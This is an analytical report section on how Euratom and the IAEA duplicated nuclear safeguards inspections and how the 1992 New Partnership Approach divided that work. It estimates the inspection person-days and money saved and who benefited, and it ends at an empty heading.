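The IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis during its inspections in the Euratom states in 1990. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, for a total of more than 600. They judge that about half that number would have been enough.

Euratom and the IAEA sampled the same batches together, but almost all the work after that was duplicated. Two sets of radioactive samples had to be packed and transported to separate laboratories for analysis. Some overlap is useful because a second laboratory can expose mistakes in the first one's work, but this check needs only a small share of the samples.

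The two bodies were also developing different video surveillance systems to do the same job. They mostly ran their research separately and duplicated resources in training. Person-days don't include any of this, so the inspection figures understate the waste.

Operators had to deal with two sets of inspectors, whose demands sometimes conflicted. Thorstensen and Chitumbo list fewer such conflicts, less intrusion and less staff time among the benefits of the later reform. This is an inspectorate's account of what operators wanted, but the complaint is plausible because a plant manager had to find escorts for both groups and had no control over how they divided their work.

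### Why the duplication lasted

The 1973 agreement told the parties to avoid *unnecessary* duplication, and each inspectorate could argue that its own checks were necessary.

Euratom had its own law to enforce. Ozga notes that it imposed safeguards provisions on each plant, whereas the IAEA had to negotiate its equivalent provisions. Euratom's early regulations required monthly inventories and allowed no exemption for small quantities in peaceful use. By 1987 its inspectors had to meet obligations under the Euratom Treaty, three separate agreements with the IAEA and the Community's promises to outside suppliers, according to *Challenges and future trends in safeguards in the European community*, a Commission conference paper. Euratom could not drop a check required by one of these obligations merely because the IAEA had made a similar check for its own purposes.

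The IAEA could not rely on Euratom's findings alone. Fischer writes that the Euratom governments had at first instructed their negotiators to keep responsibility for safeguards with Euratom, leaving the IAEA to make "spot checks" on whether Euratom was doing the job properly. The IAEA refused; the United States and the Soviet Union had already insisted that IAEA inspectors make independent measurements, and Soviet anxiety about West Germany made a Euratom monopoly on inspections impossible.

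This concern persisted after the Soviet Union dissolved. In June 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told its Board that members would not accept anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". The IAEA (1983) had readily described Euratom's system as an infrastructure for the IAEA's own safeguards. But accounts and reports are easier to share than a judgement about whether a drum contains what its label says.

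Distrust made some overlap unavoidable, and Euratom's high level of inspection made it expensive. Euratom was to do more inspection than the IAEA at every plant, however thorough the IAEA's work was. If the IAEA needed 100 person-days at a plant, the two bodies together would use more than 200. The IAEA also did more than its own criteria required, because its inspectors attended inspections that Euratom had planned for its own purposes. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute much of the later saving to planning inspections around the IAEA's criteria alone.

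Separate budgets seem to explain the duplication of laboratories, cameras and training better than the time inspectors spent on site. Each body could pay for its own equipment without asking the other, while a shared system would have required them to agree on a design and on who would pay for it. For inspections, the IAEA had a financial reason to send fewer people, because it paid for every day its inspectors spent watching Euratom. But it needed Euratom's cooperation to get the same assurance in less time.

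The rules were also hard to revise. The methods for calculating inspection effort dated from 1971 and 1972 and included a commitment to review them as technology and experience developed, but by 1979 nobody had done so. The European Commission explained that an update might endanger the "delicate compromises" that Euratom and the IAEA had reached after long and difficult talks. Neither side had much desire to negotiate again after these talks. Fischer records that they did not settle their differences over the detailed arrangements for some important plants until March 1979.

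Outsiders could not easily press for one either. The IAEA explained in 1973 that the document for each plant, which included the estimated inspection effort of both bodies, was confidential. A government in Asia or Latin America that helped pay for the IAEA's inspections could not look up how many days each inspectorate planned to spend at a German fuel plant.

### The 1991 review

By 1990 the IAEA was under pressure to make its safeguards more cost-efficient. Its members had allowed "no real growth" in its funding since 1985, while its workload kept growing, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1995 report to the US Congress, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Speakers at the 1990 conference to review the NPT called for more effective and cost-efficient safeguards, and the IAEA recalled in 1994 that Blix had made the same case to the Board in February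 1991.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA now had to look for hidden plants as well as check declared ones, and it was hard to justify keeping two inspectors a day at an LEU plant that Euratom was already inspecting.

In September 1991, senior officials on the Liaison Committee, which Euratom and the IAEA had set up under the Protocol, appointed a working group to find ways to cooperate better. Both organisations concluded that the observation regime and joint teams, which Euratom had helped to design, had led to a high level of duplication. They also found that the IAEA was wasting resources by using far more inspectors in the Euratom states than its safeguards required elsewhere.

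Thorstensen and Chitumbo, giving the IAEA's side, blame the duplication on the working arrangements. The Irish government put more weight on the law. In a written answer to the lower house of parliament, Dáil Éireann's *Nuclear Safeguards* (1992), it said that having two separate legal regimes had consistently led to duplication that was "difficult to justify". The government did not expect the reform to have any significant direct effect on Ireland, but it intended to watch for any decline in the quality of inspections.

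The working group took the view that much of the waste came from the way inspectors worked. Officials could reduce that waste themselves, whereas changing the legal regimes would have required governments to renegotiate a treaty. In April 1992 the group recommended that the two bodies abandon both the observation regime and joint teams, start talks immediately on a partnership to replace them, and keep their separate legal responsibilities.

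## How the New Partnership Approach divided the work

The working group sent its recommendations in two reports to the senior officials on the Liaison Committee in April 1992. On 28 April, Hans Blix and Cardoso e Cunha, the European Commissioner responsible for Euratom, met in Brussels, endorsed the recommendations and signed an agreement known as the New Partnership Approach (NPA). The NPA replaced the observation regime and joint teams, but the 1973 agreement stayed in force, including its rule that each body pays for its own work.

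In July 1992, a technical group of Euratom and IAEA staff began turning the principles agreed by Blix and Cardoso e Cunha into practical arrangements, and at first it moved quickly. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (1993), Belgium's delegate told the General Conference on 23 September that the two sides had already reached an initial technical agreement on many joint activities. He valued the partnership partly "for budgetary reasons" and expected it to help control the growth of the safeguards budget.

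The rest took longer. In a written answer of 5 November 1993, recorded in Hansard (1993), the British government reported considerable progress but said negotiations were still going on. On 26 November, Euratom and the IAEA agreed on revised procedures for the Liaison Committee, because the 1992 agreement required them to reconsider its role. By early 1995 they had a scheme for ordinary power reactors but were still arranging to try it out at selected plants. The new arrangements did not yet cover some types of facility.

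### One plan, and one inspector for each task

Before 1992, Euratom planned most inspections for its own purposes and the IAEA attended. Under the NPA, the two bodies first agree on how to inspect each type of facility, then plan the inspections together. They use the same procedures, instruments and measurement methods.

The plan is based on the IAEA's safeguards criteria, its internal rules on what inspectors must check at each kind of plant and how often. As far as possible, inspectors do only what the criteria require. Operators announce production runs, shipments and deliveries in advance so that one visit can cover several events.

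Planning around the criteria usually means fewer visits, but the number can rise when the IAEA changes its rules. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that in 1993 the IAEA went from one to four inspections a year at certain small sites. Each site held less than one significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but such sites in the same country together held more than half a significant quantity. A rule like this could add visits to some of the 46 research reactors and similar facilities that the NPA covered.

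The best-known part of the NPA is the principle of "one job, one person", under which one inspector, from either body, does each task once. Inspectors in joint teams had often worked this way informally. The NPA made it the rule and extended it to plants where IAEA inspectors had previously only observed. At a yearly inventory check, a Euratom inspector might weigh drums of uranium powder while an IAEA inspector takes radiation readings from fuel rods in another room. Both bodies then use all the results.

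This also determines how much each body pays. Suppose an inventory check involves 40 equally costly tasks. If Euratom does 30 of them, the EU budget covers three-quarters of the cost and the IAEA's budget covers the rest. The principle does not fix the shares, so the two bodies have to agree on them for each type of plant.

### Reactors

The 40 light-water reactors that ran on ordinary uranium fuel were the largest group of power stations under the NPA. According to Thorstensen and Chitumbo, each reactor had one physical inventory verification a year and three interim inspections at quarterly intervals. Inspectors also made extra visits when necessary to check shipments of spent fuel.

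Inspections were quarterly because of the plutonium in spent fuel. The IAEA estimated at the time that a state would need one to three months to extract the plutonium and make it into bomb parts, so it aimed to detect a diversion within three months. The scheme left out six reactors that also used MOX fuel, because fresh MOX contains plutonium and the detection goal for such fuel was one month, too short for quarterly visits.

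One inspector from either body can carry out an interim inspection, or the two bodies can split these inspections equally. Forty reactors need 120 interim inspections a year. With an equal split, each body would send an inspector to 60 of them. If both bodies attended every inspection, they would need 240 trips in total.

When a Euratom inspector goes alone, the IAEA relies on cameras:

1. The Euratom inspector removes the sealed camera unit that has been recording since the last visit and installs another.
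2. A device attached to the unit shows where the inspector installed and removed it. Without this device, a unit could spend three months filming an undisturbed pool somewhere else.
3. Euratom and IAEA staff review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

The IAEA therefore sees the recordings themselves and does not have to rely on a Euratom summary. It pays for its reviewers' time and their trip to Luxembourg, but saves the cost of sending someone to the reactor.

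The method works only if nobody can alter the recording without leaving a trace. The cameras had seals and other features to reveal tampering, but in 1995 engineers were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the systems. Until they finished, the IAEA had to trust the people handling that system somewhat more than planned.

### Fuel plants

The NPA covered four plants making LEU fuel. Each has one physical inventory verification a year and up to five routine interim inspections, depending on the plant. An interim inspection needs only one inspector. The limit of five holds only if the two bodies organise each visit to meet the IAEA's requirements. If Euratom planned a visit for another purpose and the IAEA learned nothing useful from it, the IAEA would need another visit.

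Inspectors who visit a fuel plant periodically can miss finished fuel assemblies that leave between visits. Euratom and the IAEA were discussing instruments that would measure every assembly automatically, with no inspector present. These instruments would save labour and could also check fuel that inspectors would otherwise never see.

The most ambitious change was at the MOX plant where inspectors had been present continuously. The plan was to install equipment to do much of the checking and send inspectors for only four or five days a month. This was still a forecast in early 1995, because some of the equipment was missing. Meanwhile, the IAEA normally sent one inspector to each interim inspection. At another MOX plant, Euratom and the IAEA dropped the labour-intensive scheme for following each batch of fuel, although the plant was not fully operating then.

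Thorstensen and Chitumbo maintain that monthly visits to the MOX plant meet all the requirements for detecting a diversion in time. Monthly visits do fit the IAEA's goal of detecting a diversion of fresh plutonium fuel within one month, but the IAEA estimates that a state could turn such fuel into bomb parts faster than that. A camera may record a theft the day after an inspector leaves, but it gives no warning until someone looks at the recording. The new scheme therefore reduced the chance of noticing a diversion at once, which was higher when inspectors were continuously present.

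The IAEA also had trouble meeting its timeliness goal elsewhere, and in 1993, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, it fully met the goal at only 63 per cent of facilities worldwide with plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Keeping inspectors at one European plant every day would have been difficult to justify when the IAEA fell short of the ordinary standard at more than a third of such facilities.

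By early 2010 the IAEA had finished introducing integrated safeguards in the EU. These are a reduced set of routine checks for states where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Euratom and the IAEA then revised their approaches for the main types of facility, according to *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (Koutsoyannopoulos, Kahnmeyer and colleagues, 2013).

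### Checking each other's measurements

The NPA combines "one job, one person" with quality control measures, by which each body satisfies itself that it can rely on the other's work. For example, if a Euratom inspector weighs a drum when no one from the IAEA is present, the IAEA needs some reason to believe the result, because a weighing leaves only a number and not a recording that can be watched again.

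Thorstensen and Chitumbo mention these measures several times but don't describe any. The simplest would be for one inspector to repeat a few of the other's measurements, chosen at random after the other has recorded the results. The two bodies could also test their instruments against the same reference material.

Another approach is to examine how the other body works. Koutsoyannopoulos and colleagues, who worked for the Commission, describe its decision to introduce a management system that includes the requirements of ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. One aim was to give member states and the IAEA an appropriate level of confidence in Euratom's results. Such a system is useful evidence that inspectors follow consistent procedures, but it cannot show what is in a particular drum, so an outside body would still want to repeat some measurements.

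How many it should repeat depends on what it is worried about. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a store has 100 containers and the operator has falsified ten of them. An inspector measures *n* containers chosen at random. Each falsified container has a chance of about 1 − *n*/100 of escaping the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about (1 − *n*/100)^10. For a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one, this must equal 0.1:

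n ≈ 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10)) = 100 × (1 − 0.794) ≈ 20.6

The inspector should therefore measure 21 containers. This number comes from a standard approximation and is slightly cautious. An exact calculation, which accounts for the inspector never picking the same container twice, shows that measuring 20 would be just enough and that measuring 21 gives a 92 per cent chance of finding a falsified one. Both calculations assume that measuring a falsified container always exposes it.

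If Euratom and the IAEA each measure the same 21 containers, they make 42 measurements and still have a 92 per cent chance of catching the operator. The second set guards against mistakes in the first, but it reaches no new containers. Separate random samples do better, at the same cost. A shared sample with a few rechecks is cheaper, and the result depends on who does the measuring:

| Arrangement | Measured by Euratom | Measured by the IAEA | Chance of detection if both bodies are reliable | Chance from the IAEA's own measurements |
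|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples of 21 | 21 | 21 | 99% | 92% |
| Euratom measures one sample of 21; the IAEA rechecks 5 | 21 | 5 | 92% | 42% |
| The two share one sample of 21; the IAEA rechecks 5 of Euratom's | 11 | 15 | 92% | 82% |

Each shared arrangement takes 26 measurements, 38 per cent fewer than two separate samples, and still reaches the 90 per cent target if both inspectorates are competent and honest. The extra 16 measurements in the first row would raise the chance of detection from 92 to 99 per cent, but they are probably not worth making if 90 per cent is enough.

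The last column gives the IAEA's chance of catching the operator if it can't trust Euratom's results at all. Rechecking five containers gives it only a 42 per cent chance. Sharing the sample from the start raises this to 82 per cent for the same total number of measurements, because the IAEA examines 15 containers itself. In this example, the IAEA can therefore rely less on Euratom, but it has to pay for 15 measurements instead of five.

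Five rechecks are much better at catching ordinary mistakes. If Euratom's scale is badly adjusted and every reading is wrong, a single recheck could reveal it. If ten of Euratom's 21 results are wrong, five random rechecks have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one. Five rechecks are weak only against an inspector who reports nearly everything correctly and lies about the one or two falsified containers in the sample. A few rechecks therefore suit an inspectorate that is more worried about its partner making mistakes than about its partner lying.

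The selection has to be random and can't be revealed in advance. An operator who knew which containers an inspector would choose could falsify the others, and a Euratom inspector who knew which results the IAEA would recheck could take care to get only those right. The containers also have to stay sealed or under observation between the two measurements, because otherwise a difference might only show that someone had changed the contents.

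### Who pays for shared equipment

The NPA aims to replace inspectors with instruments wherever possible, and to have both bodies use the same instruments. This removed the reason to develop two separate camera systems. But the principle of "one job, one person" does not fully cover shared equipment, because an inspector works for only one body and a camera may be used by both.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say who buys, owns or pays to repair a shared camera. Under the general rule of the 1973 agreement, each body would pay for whatever it undertook to provide, and the two would need a separate agreement to split the price.

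Euratom already had a station for reviewing camera recordings, laboratories for chemical analysis, and facilities for checking seals and calibrating instruments. When the IAEA uses these, the EU budget probably covers most of the fixed costs. This may add little to the EU's costs, because Euratom needs the same facilities for its duties under its own treaty.

The IAEA's general policy on shared equipment is clearer. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), by Tolk of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel of the IAEA, describes a "joint use arrangement", which the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve. According to *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019), everyone who shares the equipment must be a party to the arrangement. The parties can include the plant operator, the national regulator and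 a regional body such as Euratom.

The parties may share the costs of buying, running and maintaining the equipment, but neither of these presentations gives a standard formula. Control of the equipment is less negotiable. It stays under IAEA seals or seals common to both parties, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present. The IAEA approves and installs every software update. The arrangement should also specify how to handle calibration and other routine maintenance.

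Paying half the cost of a camera therefore does not give a partner equal control over it. If the camera breaks down, the partner may have to wait for someone from the IAEA in Vienna before anyone can open the box. It may also have to wait for the data, and may never receive some of it.

These restrictions exist because the operator or the authorities could misuse what they learn. Every measurement has some error, so an operator that sees the inspectors' reading before declaring how much material it has can adjust the declaration to take advantage of that error. Tolk and Zendel therefore recommend withholding the data until the operator has declared. They also warn that a partner with live data knows at once when an instrument fails and might exploit the gap in monitoring.

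Protection against tampering also costs money. The equipment and its cables need enclosures that show signs of interference, and the data need a cryptographic check that they came from the right sensor and haven't been changed. Specialists must also study how someone might defeat the whole system. Tolk and Zendel caution that these measures can make shared equipment more expensive than separate equipment, and that adding them after the design is finished may be impossible. Sharing is most likely to save money at a new plant, where the inspectorates can state their needs before anyone builds the instrument.

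One way to reduce the cost is to copy data from an instrument that the operator needs anyway. Finch and colleagues describe a Sandia device that connects to the operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible. It sends inspectors an exact, authenticated copy of the data without interfering with the plant, and was field-tested at Springfields in England. Presumably the operator would still pay for its own sensor, and the inspectorates would pay only for the copy.

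### Laboratories, research and training

Under the NPA the two bodies also share laboratory capacity, so they can take, transport and analyse fewer samples. One laboratory can serve both bodies, but the body that doesn't own it then depends on results from the other's staff.

The IAEA faced a similar problem in a separate programme at about the same time. In 1993 and 1994 it tested whether traces of uranium and plutonium in soil, water and dust could reveal undeclared nuclear work. It sent the samples to laboratories in several countries, including Australia, Russia and the United States. According to Pellaud and Hooper's *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s*, the IAEA coded the samples so that no laboratory could tell where they came from. Different laboratories analysed portions of the same sample, and their results were consistent.

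The same precautions would work for uranium powder from a fuel plant. The IAEA could send coded samples to a Euratom laboratory and have a second laboratory analyse a few of them. A dishonest analyst would not know which results to alter or which ones the IAEA would compare. The IAEA would pay for a second analysis of only those few samples.

In 1995, Pellaud and Hooper, two senior IAEA safeguards officials, listed the Euratom partnership among the measures already taken, but listed sharing equipment and laboratories with national authorities only as a possible future measure. The IAEA had therefore agreed to share more with Euratom than it generally shared with individual states.

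Research and training are easier to share, because a joint project does not require either body to accept the other's verdict on a plant. The NPA calls for cooperation that reduces both bodies' spending and produces instruments and procedures they both accept. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had already run a programme to support IAEA safeguards since 1981. Joint training also makes "one job, one person" more practical, because inspectors who have learned the same procedure can more easily judge whether a colleague has followed it.

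### Partnership or delegation

In his June 1992 statement to the IAEA's Board, Blix ruled out delegation and said an equal partnership had to guarantee the IAEA access to all the information it needed. The partnership also had to let the IAEA reach its own conclusions, with enough assurance to meet its own goals.

This standard concerns what the IAEA knows and who makes the judgement, and it does not require an IAEA inspector to do all of the work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo go further and claim that the IAEA "performs all the required activities" under its criteria. That is hard to reconcile with their own account of reactors, where a Euratom inspector may carry out an interim inspection alone. In that case the IAEA leaves at least the visit to Euratom, even if it reviews the recordings afterwards.

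The reactor scheme meets Blix's standard fairly well. Reactor fuel comes in large, countable items, and cameras can record whether anyone moves them. IAEA staff see the recordings themselves and can disagree with their Euratom colleagues about what they show. If the tamper-indicating devices work, it matters little which body's inspector changed the camera.

The case is less clear for measurements of powder and pellets, because the IAEA cannot reconstruct a weighing it did not see. Its independence then depends on how many measurements it makes itself and how many of Euratom's it repeats. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give no figures for either, so we cannot tell from their article how much assurance the quality control measures provided. It is somewhat reassuring that the IAEA normally kept sending an inspector to interim inspections at the MOX plant, where the material was most dangerous.

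A sceptic could also point to the IAEA's own rules on equipment. Tolk and Zendel write that, unless the Director General orders otherwise, the IAEA must treat a partner in shared equipment as a potential adversary. It should assume this adversary has the resources of a state, can obtain a copy of the equipment to practise on, and can make perfect counterfeits of its casing. They add that without proper protection, the IAEA's only valid answer when asked whether anyone has tampered with its data is "I don't know". By that standard, the IAEA should not leave a camera without a working tamper-indicating device to a Euratom inspector alone.

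But if the IAEA treated everything Euratom did with this much suspicion, it would have to repeat most of the measurements, and the two bodies would again pay for the same work twice. The NPA makes more sense if the IAEA assumes that Euratom's inspectors would not conspire with an operator, but still checks enough to catch mistakes and make a conspiracy risky. That assumption is reasonable for an inspectorate with staff from many countries and a record of punishing operators. A government that still regarded Euratom as a group of states inspecting themselves would want the IAEA to do more of the measuring.

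Euratom also had to take the risk of relying on the IAEA's work. Under "one job, one person" it accepts measurements by IAEA inspectors, but the Commission keeps its own duties under Article 77 and cannot excuse a wrong conclusion by saying that the IAEA did the weighing. The quality control measures therefore have to cover both bodies' work, and each body has to use some of the effort it saves to check the other.

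## How much inspection effort was saved and who benefited

Even with these extra checks, the IAEA spent far fewer days at European plants. Its effort in the Euratom states without nuclear weapons fell by 60 per cent between 1990–91 and early 1995. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give this total and separate figures for an LEU fuel plant in Germany and two MOX fuel plants, labelled A and B here. The last row of the table is the total minus those three plants.

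| IAEA person-days a year | Before the NPA | Under the NPA | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plants under the 1973 agreement | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 (60%) |
| German LEU plant | 450 | 65 | 385 (86%) |
| MOX plant A | 650 | 330 | 320 (49%) |
| MOX plant B | 410 | 290 | 120 (29%) |
| All other plants | 1,490 | 515 | 975 (65%) |

The last row is approximate because the new figure for MOX plant B dates from 1993 and the new total dates from slightly later. Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected plant B to need only 150 person-days once all its monitoring equipment was in place.

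Nearly all the figures on the NPA come from the two inspectorates, which designed it and wanted it to succeed. There was little outside scrutiny. Rübig (2002) noted in *Report on the Commission report to the European Parliament and the Council* that no independent body had evaluated Euratom's safeguards work since that work began. The Commission did not set up an expert group to review it until 2001.

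### How much of the fall came from the NPA

Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute the fall to the NPA "coupled with the shutdown of two large facilities". They do not name the facilities or say how much inspection these had needed. MOX plant A was also not fully operating, so it would probably have needed less inspection even without the NPA.

The three fuel plants account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days saved. The other 975 came from the remaining plants, where effort fell by 65 per cent, compared with 55 per cent at the three fuel plants combined. This is odd, because Thorstensen and Chitumbo call the three plants extreme cases, so the others should have had less wasted effort to cut. The shutdowns are the most likely explanation.

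Some American figures help to show how much difference a shutdown could make. Fishbone and Sanborn (1994), in *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, estimated the work needed to verify a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. They worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and based their typical figures largely on IAEA experience:

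| Type of plant | Typical IAEA person-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reprocessing plant | 935 |
| Older MOX plant | 735 |
| Highly automated MOX plant | 390 |
| LEU fuel plant | 80 |
| Light-water reactor | 9 |
| MOX or reprocessing plant after shutdown | 30 |

By these figures, shutting down one older MOX plant would save about 700 person-days a year, and shutting down one reprocessing plant about 900. Either shutdown alone could therefore explain most of the 975.

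The NPA had some effect beyond the three fuel plants. The IAEA stopped visiting small facilities more often than its criteria required, and the two bodies divided the tasks at yearly inventory checks. But ordinary reactors cannot have contributed much to the savings. Fishbone and Sanborn allow one person-day for an interim inspection at a reactor, so skipping half of the 120 interim inspections would save the IAEA only about 60 person-days a year. That scheme was still at the planning stage in early 1995.

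The German LEU plant is the best evidence that the NPA worked. Before the reform, the IAEA spent more than five times the typical 80 person-days there, and afterwards it spent slightly under 80. Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not mention any drop in the plant's production.

MOX plant A is much weaker evidence. An older MOX plant typically takes 735 person-days of inspection, 400 of them for following material through production on two shifts a day. Without production, it would need only the other 335. The IAEA spent about 330 at plant A under the NPA, though the match may be a coincidence. There were so few MOX plants in the world that the typical figure may partly reflect the old European arrangements. Still, lower production could explain most of this saving, although Thorstensen and Chitumbo credit the decision to stop following each batch of fuel.

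The German LEU plant and MOX plant B together saved 505 person-days, very probably because of the NPA. The IAEA's initial estimate was similar. In September 1993, Blix told member states in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* that the NPA had saved about half of the 1,000 person-days it was meant to save by the end of the year. He said the main reason was that the observation regime and joint teams had ended in practice.

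Blix expected the NPA to save about 2,000 person-days in all. By early 1995 inspection effort had fallen by 1,800 person-days, but the shutdowns accounted for part of that, and some types of facility were not yet under the new arrangements. The NPA had therefore probably saved at least 500 but fewer than 1,800 person-days a year by then, and the evidence does not allow a much narrower range.

The IAEA might also have made some of these cuts without the NPA. Its worldwide effort dropped from 10,381 person-days in 1990 to 9,442 in 1991, the year before the NPA began. In its annual report for 1991, the IAEA reported that it had reduced inspections at reactors using MOX fuel by relying more on seals and cameras, and had negotiated a "substantial reduction" at an unnamed MOX plant.

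The IAEA's inspection effort also fell later at Sellafield, which the NPA did not cover. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2001), it went from about 290 person-days in 1994 to about 190 in 2000 because the agency was concentrating on the main plutonium stores.

There appear to be no public figures for the later 1990s showing whether the IAEA's total in the Euratom states without nuclear weapons stayed near 1,200, or whether MOX plant B ever reached 150. The British government told Parliament that the IAEA did not routinely publish its inspection effort in Britain either (Hansard, 1997).

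### What the savings were worth in money

Fishbone and Sanborn convert the effort into dollars, using a method they call "very crude". In 1993 the IAEA's safeguards department had a budget of $65 million and carried out 8,153 person-days of inspection, which works out to about $8,000 per person-day. (Their summary gives 8,513, apparently a slip.) At that rate, 1,800 person-days would be worth $14.4 million a year, or 22 per cent of the department's budget.

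The IAEA did not save that much cash. The $8,000 spreads the cost of the whole department over its inspection days, and most of that cost remains when an inspector stays in Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1994), staff accounted for 60 per cent of safeguards costs, and equipment and travel for 13 per cent each. If travel took the same share of the 1993 budget, it came to about $1,040 per person-day, and cutting 1,800 person-days would save about $1.9 million in travel. The actual saving was probably smaller, because European plants are closer to Vienna than many others.

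The more valuable saving was inspectors' time. Fishbone and Sanborn put the inspection divisions' professional staff at about 200, which works out at roughly 40 person-days of inspection per inspector a year. At that rate, 1,800 person-days is a year's inspection work for about 44 people. Inspectors spend most of the year on work outside the plants, so the NPA did not free 44 inspectors.

Person-days do not include that other work. The IAEA listed much of it in 1994: analysing inspection data, writing reports, following up discrepancies, keeping records, training staff, developing equipment and negotiating the detailed arrangements with states. Making fewer visits reduces some of this work, since there are fewer results to analyse, but has very little effect on other parts, such as training.

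The NPA also created work that is not included in the count of person-days. Officials from both bodies had to negotiate, plan inspections and review recordings together. At MOX plant B, the fall in person-days also doesn't account for the cost of buying and maintaining the instruments that were to replace inspectors, or of reviewing the data from those instruments.

Travel can distort the comparison too. One five-day stay at a plant uses as many person-days as five one-day visits, but the visits require five trips instead of one. Replacing a continuous presence with short monthly visits may therefore save a smaller share of travel costs than of person-days.

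Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much money the NPA saved. The IAEA would have struggled to produce one because its accounts recorded spending by type, such as salaries and equipment. To price inspections at a single plant, it had to make assumptions about how to divide shared costs and how long equipment would last. In 1994 it was collecting costs for individual plants so that it could compare different ways of inspecting them. A British minister confirmed in Hansard (1998) that neither inspectorate broke down its safeguards costs by country, and cautioned that inspection days gave "only a partial indication" of the total.

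The savings on laboratory work are just as uncertain, because Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not report how many samples the two bodies took under the NPA.

### Where the IAEA used the savings

Blix reported in 1993 that the IAEA was using the savings for other work, notably technical visits and other safeguards activities in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. Thirteen of these states, including Russia, had substantial nuclear activities. The IAEA helped them set up or improve national systems to account for nuclear material, protect it and control its import and export. Wedekind and Larrimore, in *IAEA symposium on international safeguards*, report that from 1992 to early 1994 this work included 24 fact-finding missions or technical visits and 16 training events.

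Training courses and fact-finding missions are not inspections, so they probably do not appear in the count of person-days. This may partly explain why the worldwide total kept falling, to 8,153 in 1993, while the IAEA was taking on more work. It also means person-days cannot show how much the former Soviet states gained from the reduction in Europe.

The IAEA badly needed the spare capacity. The amount of nuclear material under its safeguards, measured in significant quantities, almost doubled between 1986 and 1992, while its members allowed no real growth in its budget. In 1993 it was also checking South Africa's account of its abandoned weapons programme and investigating inconsistencies in North Korea's declarations. Even with the savings, the IAEA wrote in its annual report for 1993 that financial constraints had led it to cut back inspections under its voluntary-offer agreements with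 the nuclear-weapon states.

There was a good case for moving inspection effort away from western Europe. The Office of Technology Assessment argued in 1995 that making sure states had no hidden plants was probably more important than small improvements in inspections at declared ones. A four hundredth person-day of inspection in a year at a German low-enriched uranium plant would have added very little. In 1990 and 1991, the Euratom states without nuclear weapons took up about 30 per cent of the IAEA's inspection effort worldwide. By early 1995 their share was probably nearer 15 per cent, and countries elsewhere got more for their contributions.

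The IAEA also used the NPA as a trial for reforms elsewhere. By 1995 it was running field trials of some of the cheaper procedures under Programme 93+2, its plan to make safeguards stronger and less costly worldwide. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought parts of the NPA could work outside Europe wherever the IAEA had partners with enough technical ability and could still reach independent conclusions.

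### What operators gained

Plant operators also clearly benefited, because they received fewer IAEA inspectors and both inspectorates now followed the same procedures. At the German LEU plant, IAEA inspectors spent 385 fewer person-days a year. If each inspector had needed a separate escort, the plant would have saved the time of nearly two full-time employees. The actual saving was probably smaller, because one employee could have escorted inspectors from both bodies.

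In return, operators had to tell the inspectorates their plans in advance. Thorstensen and Chitumbo count this as a benefit to operators because it allows better planning. But it also takes staff time, and a plant that changes its schedule has to tell the inspectors.

The NPA also did not relieve operators of their own accounting. The British minister who answered the question about costs in 1998 pointed out that operators had to maintain accounts of their nuclear material as well as receive inspectors. A plant needs these accounts whether one inspectorate visits it or two. Operators do not seem to have published figures of their own, so any estimate of their gain is a guess.

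### Whether Euratom and its member states saved money

It is much harder to tell whether Euratom saved anything. Thorstensen and Chitumbo give figures for individual plants, but only for the IAEA's effort. "One job, one person" should have saved time for both bodies wherever each had been doing the same task. But if an IAEA inspector had been watching a Euratom inspector do a job, and the Euratom inspector now did it alone, only the IAEA saved a person-day.

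Euratom's overall effort remained large. In 1996 it spent just over 3,000 person-days in Britain, about 30 per cent of its total, which implies some 10,000 person-days in all. Rübig gives 17,000 for 1999 and 2000 together, or 8,500 a year. This suggests that effort fell by about 15 per cent in the late 1990s. However, both figures date from after the NPA began, and they do not show where Euratom made the cuts.

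More than 60 per cent of Euratom's inspection effort in 1999 and 2000 went to the plutonium plants at Sellafield and at La Hague in France. That left fewer than 3,400 person-days a year for all other plants in the EU combined. Before 1992, Euratom probably spent more than 3,000 person-days a year in the member states without nuclear weapons alone. Its effort in those states may well have fallen, particularly as the later figure also includes Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995. But the two ranges overlap, so they do not prove a fall. Rübig's breakdown also has no separate figure for fuel plants, where the NPA cut the IAEA's effort most.

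Euratom had plenty of work elsewhere for any inspectors the NPA freed. It increased its inspection effort in Britain by more than 1,000 person-days between 1989 and 1996, and kept inspectors at Sellafield and Dounreay almost continually.

There is no sign of a budget cut either. The European Parliament's *Office du contrôle de sécurité d'Euratom OCSE. Rapport 1999-2000* puts the operating funds for Euratom safeguards in the 2001 EU budget at €17.7 million, almost all of which Euratom committed. The large plutonium plants still accounted for much of the spending, although Euratom had already made its main investments there. One year's figure cannot show a trend, but in 2002 the Parliament's industry committee wanted the budget to grow, citing the increasing amount of nuclear material and the countries about to join the EU.

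No member state seems to have paid less because of the NPA. Germany had the largest known cut in inspection effort at a single plant, but this did not entitle it to a lower bill from either inspectorate.

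## Disputes over duplication and control after 1992

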